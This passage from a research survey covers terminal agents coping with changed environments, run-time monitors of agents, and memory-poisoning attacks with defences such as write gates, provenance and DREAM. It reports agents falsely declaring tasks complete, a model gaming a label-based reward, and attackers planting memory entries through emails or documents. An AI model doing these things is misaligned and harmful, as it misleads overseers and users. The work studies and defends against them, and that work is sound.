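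5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times, and at least one run must succeed.
6. The model checks that every successful run adapted to the change and that no run tried to cheat the grader.

The agent receives the original instruction, with no hint that the task has changed. The final test sets contain 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least four out of five for how plausible they would be in practice.

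AGNI's grader checks only whether the agent recovers, not whether the owner would accept how it did so. An agent that restores write access to /workspace therefore passes. In a real project, someone may have made the directory read-only on purpose, and the agent should then ask before changing it back.

### The effect on success rates

Seven models attempted each task five times. These are their success rates on the Endless Terminals set:

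| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Changed-task runs that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | – |

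The average score also fell on the other two sets. On TB-Lite it was 63.6% before the changes and 37.6% after them, and on Terminal-Bench 2 it was 56.2% before and 39.8% after. Skill at the original tasks does not reliably predict how well a model adapts. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and almost 13 points lower after them.

The changes came from GPT-5.5's runs, but they were relevant to the other models too, because between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks used the altered component. The selection probably favours GPT-5.5, because AGNI discarded every change on which it failed all eight attempts. The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning, which can affect results substantially. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

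To separate finding the change from coping with it, the researchers ran the tasks again with the change stated in the instruction, but without advice on what to do. If $P$ is the success rate under each condition, the share of the loss that this recovers is

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{told}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{changed}}}$$

An agent that drops from 84% to 53%, then reaches 75% when told what has changed, has recovered 22 of the 31 points it lost, or 71%. The seven models recovered an average of 71.7% of their losses, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing what has changed, and the rest remains even when the agent knows.

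This is an optimistic estimate of what a detector could achieve, because the agents already knew exactly what was different when they made a plan. A bare warning that something doesn't fit would give them much less information.

### From observation to a new strategy

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label how far each run got in dealing with the change. The read-only directory illustrates what each stage requires:

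| Stage | Example | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The terminal reports that it can't write the file | – | – |
| Recognised | The agent remarks that this write should have worked | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | The agent finds that the directory is read-only | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | A different method gets past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Task completed, according to the grader | The results are where the task requires them | 74.5% | 35.5% |

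GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often. Once they had, GPT-5.5 almost always found a method that worked, while Grok-4.20 did so about 59% of the time.

Better detection alone would therefore help Grok-4.20 only modestly. If it recognised every change and followed up as it does now, it would revise its strategy successfully in about 59% of runs, up from 47%. If it recognised no more changes than before but followed up as well as GPT-5.5, the figure would be about 77%. (Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.5 with high effort, so part of the difference may be due to the settings. GPT-5.5 was also labelling its own runs.)

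Weaker models often keep repeating a failed approach. After one repeat, Grok-4.20 repeated the approach again at the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Changing the approach is less reliable when the model doesn't know why the first one failed. When Grok-4.20 found a way past the obstacle after a diagnosis, it completed 64% of the tasks, compared with 20% without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Tasks that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to finish, so the diagnosis may not account for the whole difference.

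In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between seeing and acting when they placed complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps, agents saw documentation of a command that returns the whole solution in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. Some models may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so this is weaker evidence than the AGNI runs, where agents had to respond to the change to do the job properly.

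### Changes that are easy to miss

A read-only directory produces an error message as soon as the agent tries to write to it. Some of AGNI's other changes are easier to miss, because the work can look finished when it is wrong:

| Change | What the agent saw | A response that worked |
|---|---|---|
| The log files use a different text encoding | A search for errors and warnings found none | Inspect the raw bytes, then decode the files before counting |
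| The list of software releases repeats its header line | The script wrote four files instead of three | Read the list and skip the extra header |
| An environment setting overrides the program's database address | The program built without errors | Start the program, read the error and set the address explicitly |
| Git reuses an old decision about conflicting edits | Git reported a merge error but marked the conflict as resolved | Compare the text with the edit the user asked for |

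In the first case, one GPT-5.5 run found the zeros suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and then reported that the logs contained no errors or warnings. A run of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini examined the files and got the counts right. In the second case, a GPT-OSS-120B run saw that there were still four files and declared the task complete anyway. In the third, a GPT-5.5 run never started the program it had built, so the fault appeared only when the grader started it.

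To catch such a change, the agent has to compare the result with what the task implies. Three releases, for example, should produce three files. The agent also has to check the result when it reuses a stored fix, because a rerun migration command can exit normally even if the tables still don't match the code.

### Training on changed environments

Ordinary training on terminal tasks improves performance without closing the gap. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mainly with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. They then tested it on Endless Terminals tasks that it had not seen:

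| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| GRPO on unchanged tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| ECHO on unchanged tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| GRPO, with changes in half the tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| GRPO on each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same model, prompted to label its actions | 61.3% | 32.6% |
| GRPO on both versions, with labels during training | 64.3% | 37.9% |

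The model has to label every command EXECUTE, INSPECT, DIAGNOSE, REVISE or VERIFY. Together, the changed environments and the labels raised success on changed tasks from 11.1% to 37.9%. Success on original tasks rose too, and a gap of 26 points remained between the two. On TB-Lite, training on both versions without labels raised success on changed tasks from 2.7% to only 5.0%.

ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. A model trained with ECHO on no changed environments did nearly as well on changed tasks as one trained with GRPO on changed environments. One possible explanation is that a model with better predictions detects wrong output sooner, although ECHO also made the model better at terminal tasks in general.

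Rewarding the labels directly had mixed results. One version rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a failure that it had labelled DIAGNOSE or REVISE. The share of failures followed by one of these labels within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. However, the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and command patterns, so the model could earn it with a wrong diagnosis. A version that also rewarded checking and finishing the task reached 38.8% success on changed tasks, barely more than training with the labels alone.

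### Monitors outside the agent

If an agent doesn't respond to what it sees, a developer can add a run-time monitor, a separate program that follows the agent's actions and their results and can interrupt the agent. The most direct version compares each result with an expected one. A stored entry could supply the expected result. For example, if releasing the connection is the right fix, the next write should succeed. Skill-V's contracts already list what should be observable when a run follows a skill, though the system checks the list after the run.

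Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose a two-layer monitor. In the first layer, a detector on each stream of incoming data flags inputs unlike those the agent learned from. A flag activates the second layer, which shows how the agent is handling the input, for instance through its written reasoning. A human operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or switches to a cautious fallback. In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. A detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading, but the operator sees that the agent has interpreted it as a possible leak and acted cautiously, so the operator does not need to intervene.

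Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal lacks extensive empirical validation. Their case for the added layer is sound, because an unusual input doesn't mean that the agent is failing. However, the detector may never flag environmental novelty. "Operation not permitted" is a common terminal message. It is significant only because it follows a command that used to work, and a detector that examines each input separately can't detect that. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the action, and waiting for a person rules out fast decisions.

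*Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that similarity search and other standard anomaly detectors, applied to off-the-shelf embeddings, were inadequate for checking agents' runs. It instead trains a small model on sequences of steps, to take their order into account. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action before the agent executes it. The monitor uses fixed algorithms to look for signs that the run is going off course, and consults an adviser only if they find some. Detection therefore doesn't depend on a language model whose verdict on the same run can vary.

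### Tests of monitors in 2026

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect faulty runs and identify the step where the fault began, so that the agent can return to the state before that step. To create examples, they altered one step of a correct run and had a language model continue from there. Some of the altered runs failed, some wasted steps, and some carried on when the task was impossible or already complete.

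On new runs of the same kinds of task, the monitor reached an average F1 of 81.8% over normal and faulty runs, compared with 70.4% for the same model before training. It identified the faulty step and described the fault acceptably in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. When the researchers left household tasks out of the training data and tested on them, detection remained high at 83.1%, but the monitor identified the step correctly less often, in 38.3% of cases.

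An agent that used this monitor to go back and retry would often not have the right place to restart from. The experiments measured how well the monitor detected and located faults, but did not test whether retrying improved success. Half of the test runs contained faults, all of them inserted, so a smaller share of alarms would probably be correct in a working agent where faults are rare.

A much simpler monitor did worse than chance. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a program checked the records an agent already produces, without calling a language model, in about seven millionths of a second per run. It flagged 186 tasks for the agent to abstain on. An agent without the monitor got 100 of those wrong, while the same number of tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of this difference is variation between runs. The monitor also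 failed to detect tool calls that the researchers had corrupted but kept valid. It raised an alarm in 3.2% of runs with a corrupted call and 3.5% of runs without one, because the corrupted calls ran normally. Such a monitor can catch execution errors, but it would miss the log files with a new encoding.

### When to interrupt

Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because agents repair many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on the desktop benchmark, in a median of two steps, and from 32.8% on the web tasks, in a median of three.

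When an agent visibly recognised an error before recovering, it usually did so about one step after making it. Correction time varied more, and the slowest complete recovery took 78 steps. This agrees with AGNI's finding that recognising a problem is often easier than correcting it. Partial recovery was of little use. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

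A monitor should therefore interrupt mainly for errors that the agent won't fix. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor, ReCoF, to recognise these from the task and up to five recent steps. Depending on the agent's model, 28% to 30% of its alarms concerned errors that the agent later fixed, and it missed 25% to 41% of the errors that the agent didn't fix. It did better than five alternatives, four of them existing monitoring methods adapted for the same purpose. But the study used recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether interrupting would have helped.

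The risk of waiting also depends on the next action. Two more steps matter little if the agent is reading files, but may be too many if it is about to delete records. ReCoF predicts only whether the agent will recover, so a developer would have to add a separate rule for actions that the agent can't undo.

An agent may also learn something from recovery that it can use later in the same run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. Part of this difference may arise because some types of error are consistently easier to fix. The agent loses what it learns this way when the session ends unless it saves it to the store.

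## How new cases, repeated errors and planted entries change the store

When an agent solves a case it had flagged as novel, it can store the solution so that the next case of that kind is covered. Adaptive resonance theory networks similarly create a new category for an input that no existing category accepts. Every entry changes what the detector later treats as familiar. A bad entry therefore hides a gap without filling it, because the search now finds a close match.

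### SAGE: a novelty test before writing

Many memory systems ask a language model what to do with each new fact. Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, replace most of those calls with a calculation on embeddings:

1. A language model extracts candidate facts from a conversation, such as "the user prefers morning meetings", and an embedding model computes an embedding $c$ of length 1 for each.
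2. The system computes how much support the $N$ stored embeddings $m_i$ give the candidate:

$$s = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\kappa\, m_i \cdot c}\right)$$

3. It converts the support into a novelty score, $\nu = (1-s)/2$.
4. It adds the fact if $\nu$ is at least $\tau + 0.025$ and ignores it if $\nu$ is below the threshold $\tau$. If $\nu$ falls between the two, a language model merges the fact with an existing entry.

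Here are three candidates for an invented store of three entries, with $\kappa = 10$ and $\tau = 0.075$:

| Similarity to the three entries | Novelty | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.105 | Add |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.077 | Merge |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.050 | Ignore |

The best match is 0.9 every time, so the difference comes from the other entries. This effect may be much weaker in practice. SAGE estimates $\kappa$ from how tightly the stored embeddings cluster, and the estimate is about 256 for moderately clustered embeddings of 384 numbers. In a store of 1,000 entries, the score $s$ is then at most 0.027 below the best cosine.

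Because cut-offs drift as a store grows, SAGE adapts the threshold by aiming for

$$\tau^\star = 0.025 + 0.25\,e^{-2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of entries divided by the volume they occupy along their 16 main directions of variation. A moving average smooths the changes. As the store fills up, the threshold falls from about 0.275 towards 0.025, so a fact needs less novelty to get in.

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. With all seven open models, its answers shared more words with the reference answers than those of Mem0, which has a language model make every decision. With GPT-4o-mini, SAGE saved money at a small loss of quality:

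| | Mem0 | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality, graded by a language model | 53.5 | 52.2 |
| Model calls for writing | 3,217 | 2,297 |
| Time for writing | 39.3 minutes | 15.7 minutes |
| Cost of writing | $1.24 | $0.36 |

Most of the remaining calls extract facts, which both systems do. The grade fell most on questions about time, from 42.7 to 35.4. With one small model, a fixed threshold of 0.10 scored slightly higher on word overlap than the adaptive one (32.4 against 31.2), but a fixed threshold of 0.30 scored only 4.8, presumably because the system ignored too many facts.

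### A new fact and an uncovered case

SAGE checks whether a fact is new to the store, while a no-match flag has to show whether the store can guide a task. A user's new phone number is a new fact, but it doesn't mean the agent lacks guidance for a task. Another log of an unsolved fault may add no information, but the agent still can't fix the fault. The SAGE tests left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions because those measure abstention, so the results don't show how well SAGE's score would work as a no-match flag.

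A write gate can prevent the store from gaining a case it lacks. Suppose the agent solves the stale migration and records the log with the fix. If the log makes up most of the text, the record's embedding lies close to that of the locked-database entry, and SAGE may ignore the new record as redundant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can drop distinct facts with similar embeddings. A developer could exempt from the gate any case that the agent had flagged as novel, or have the agent embed the cause and the fix separately from the log.

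When an agent flags a case as new, it has a problem but no solution yet. If it stores the log with its first guess, the next search for the same problem returns that guess with a near-perfect similarity score. It is safer to mark the case as unresolved and add a fix only after a test has confirmed it.

### Error reproduction

A wrong rule can come back after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. For example, an agent might have a stored rule to release the connection whenever SQLite reports an error. In the stale migration, it releases the connection, then also reruns the migration, and the write succeeds. The record now shows a released connection followed by success, so a model that draws lessons from successful runs may write the same rule again.

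Deleting the original rule leaves those records in place. After a few rounds, the store may hold several versions of the rule and many runs that seem to confirm it, although all of them come from one mistake. A density score would rate this part of the store as especially familiar.

The paper splits one pass through the loop into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the records behind a new rule include a run made with a faulty rule in the prompt, $\alpha$ the chance that the new rule is then faulty, and $\eta$ the chance that the system stores it. The chance of all three is

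$$q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, this is 18%. A developer can lower $q$ by excluding affected runs, or lower $\eta$ by checking rules before storing them.

The direct evidence that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules is weak. Wang and colleagues labelled a rule faulty if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules with a faulty ancestor were faulty more often than rules without one, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which could produce the same pattern, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

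### Keeping records and discarding rules

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past runs and their outcomes but never stores rules derived from them. For each task, it either shows the agent similar records or has a model use them to write guidance, which it discards after the task. The guidance can be a pattern of successful actions, an overall plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. The system chooses among these four options by how well each worked on up to ten similar tasks, with a small penalty for an extra model call and a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

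The researchers ran ten rounds of 50 training tasks with three open models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These are the averages over the nine combinations on separate test tasks:

| What the store keeps | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Derived rules | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |

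Adding rules to the records lowered average success. In a more direct comparison, the system generated guidance the same way but either discarded or stored it. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of tasks with the guidance discarded and 26.7% with it stored. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively.

Temporary guidance can still cause repeated errors, because it shapes the run, the record of the run stays in the store, and a model may later draw the same wrong lesson from that record. This effect could be strong, since agents tend to follow full records closely. Keeping guidance temporary also gives up the benefit of reusing a reliable rule.

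### When the choice of what to delete matters

Another way to limit bad entries is to cap the size of the store and delete the least useful ones. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested this with TraceRetain, which scores entries on features such as success, age, frequency of use and redundancy. It keeps the best 50. In the noisy condition, three failed records of the same task followed each real one, so 75% of the writes were distractors. The agent used GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld:

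| Policy | Tasks solved of 100, clean | Tasks solved of 100, noisy | Relevant entries in the top five, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86.0 | 88 | – |
| Keep everything | 97.5 | 95 | 20.2% → 12.4% |
| Delete the oldest | 96.0 | 94 | 15.8% → 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 96.0 | 97 | 16.9% → 16.6% |

The policies hardly differed on clean tasks. With distractors, the quality of the retrieved entries differed clearly between policies, but the differences in tasks solved were still within the margin of error.

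The store that kept everything returned entries with the highest average similarity, 0.87 compared with 0.82 for TraceRetain, even though fewer of them were relevant. The distractors had the same task description as the real records, so they matched the query just as well. A developer who looked only at the match scores would have thought the polluted store was better.

The test favoured TraceRetain, as Reddy points out, because the distractors were failed runs and the scorer penalises failure. A wrong entry that looks like a success would be harder to remove.

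### Planted entries

An attacker may be able to plant an entry by controlling an email, web page or document from which the agent takes notes. If the entry resembles the requests it is meant to affect, the best similarity score is high and a detector based on that score does not flag those requests as novel. Distance and density scores have the same weakness because they also measure resemblance. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted.

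A planted entry is most likely to cause a wrong action when the store has no sound entry to contradict it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) gave six models simulated office tasks, such as paying invoices, with false details planted in the documents they read. For five of the six, a false detail led to a wrong action more often when the user had never supplied the true one (44% to 100% of cases) than when it contradicted the user (20% to 82%). When two conflicting entries carried source labels and a model used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. Labels help less in a novel case, because there is no trusted entry to choose.

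### Validation before admission

Screening an entry's text catches hidden instructions better than false statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a filter that detected 83.2% of one set of hidden instructions. The same filter rejected none of 360 plainly worded false statements, because recognising them as false required evidence beyond their wording.

Narrower rules about what an agent may store leave fewer entries to check. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often on an agent with a conservative storage policy. Filters that use trust scores need careful calibration. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that such a filter can block every entry at one threshold and miss subtle attacks at another.

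Review can also catch the agent's own bad rules. In a side test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 assessed each new skill before a rule-based memory stored it, and success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A skill can pass review and still not help with the current task. For a repair procedure, testing it on a fault with a known cause would be a stronger check than reading the text.

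### Provenance

Provenance is a record of where an entry came from. One use is to add a trust term to the match score. An untrusted entry then outranks a trusted one only if its advantage in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{w_t\,\Delta}{w_s}$$

where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights of trust and similarity, and $\Delta$ is the difference in trust. In Karunanidhi's tests, $\Delta$ was 0.7 and the planted entries had an advantage of 0.32. Without an attack, the system answered 85.0% of 120 questions correctly.

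| Weight on trust | Margin | Accuracy with planted entries | Accuracy when the true evidence is untrusted (no attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| Weak | 0.175 | 31.7% | – |
| Strong | 0.544 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

The weak setting, the product's default, made no significant difference. The strong one helped against planted entries but made genuine evidence from outside sources impossible to retrieve. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of results that untrusted entries can fill, but has not tested this.

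Another option is to restrict what untrusted entries can do. In Motwani's tests, planted details succeeded in 2% to 93% of cases without a defence, depending on the model. When the models could see the source labels, the rate fell to 1% or less for four of them, but was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. When the program running the agent also required the user to confirm untrusted details before acting on them, no attack succeeded on five models. On Llama, 5% of attacks still succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten.

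With no attacker present, this protection reduced the share of requests completed without the user's involvement to 86% for every model. The agent had to check each legitimate outside fact with the user once, then stored it as the user's own statement. Real results could be worse, because the simulated user always knew the right answer and the planted texts did not adapt to the defence.

The record of an entry's origin also has to survive rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that an agent's summary of a web page can read like the agent's own knowledge. Its system ties an entry's permission to act to the entry's recorded origin. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise relies on data kept by the platform instead of the note's wording. Merging causes a different problem. When Motwani's system merged a user's answer with an untrusted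 note, the result became untrusted, and the more careful models asked the user again. A merge step like SAGE's would therefore need to keep trusted and untrusted entries apart.

### Repair

If the store records sources, a developer can retract a bad document and everything derived from it. Of the planted items that Motwani's agents had saved, 67% to 93% were still there after retraction when the store had no source records, and none were when it did. The test did not count the sound entries that were also deleted, which would have included facts noted in the same session as a planted document.

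An agent can also correct entries as it works. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over three rounds of questions with a mixture of sound and misleading memories. By the third round, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers in 76.9% of cases. Safety instructions reduced this to 45.4%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 16.7%. On tasks that used tools, however, the correction tool lowered the rate only from 83.1% to 70.0%. Most models did worse when simulated users praised risky shortcuts, so a store can deteriorate without an attacker.

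*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a system for reducing the influence of bad entries when nobody knows which ones they are. DREAM adds slight random noise to each stored embedding and scores how stable the embedding remains. It gradually lowers the weight of entries that score far below the average, and multiplies each entry's match score by its weight. Once a planted entry's weight is near zero, a minimum match score can again reveal that nothing stored fits. In a hospital-records agent with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 70.8% to 85.0%.

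Liu and colleagues assume that most entries are sound. The stability score measures the geometry of embeddings and does not test whether an entry is true. After an agent repeats its errors, faulty rules may be numerous and similar to one another, so they could pass as normal.
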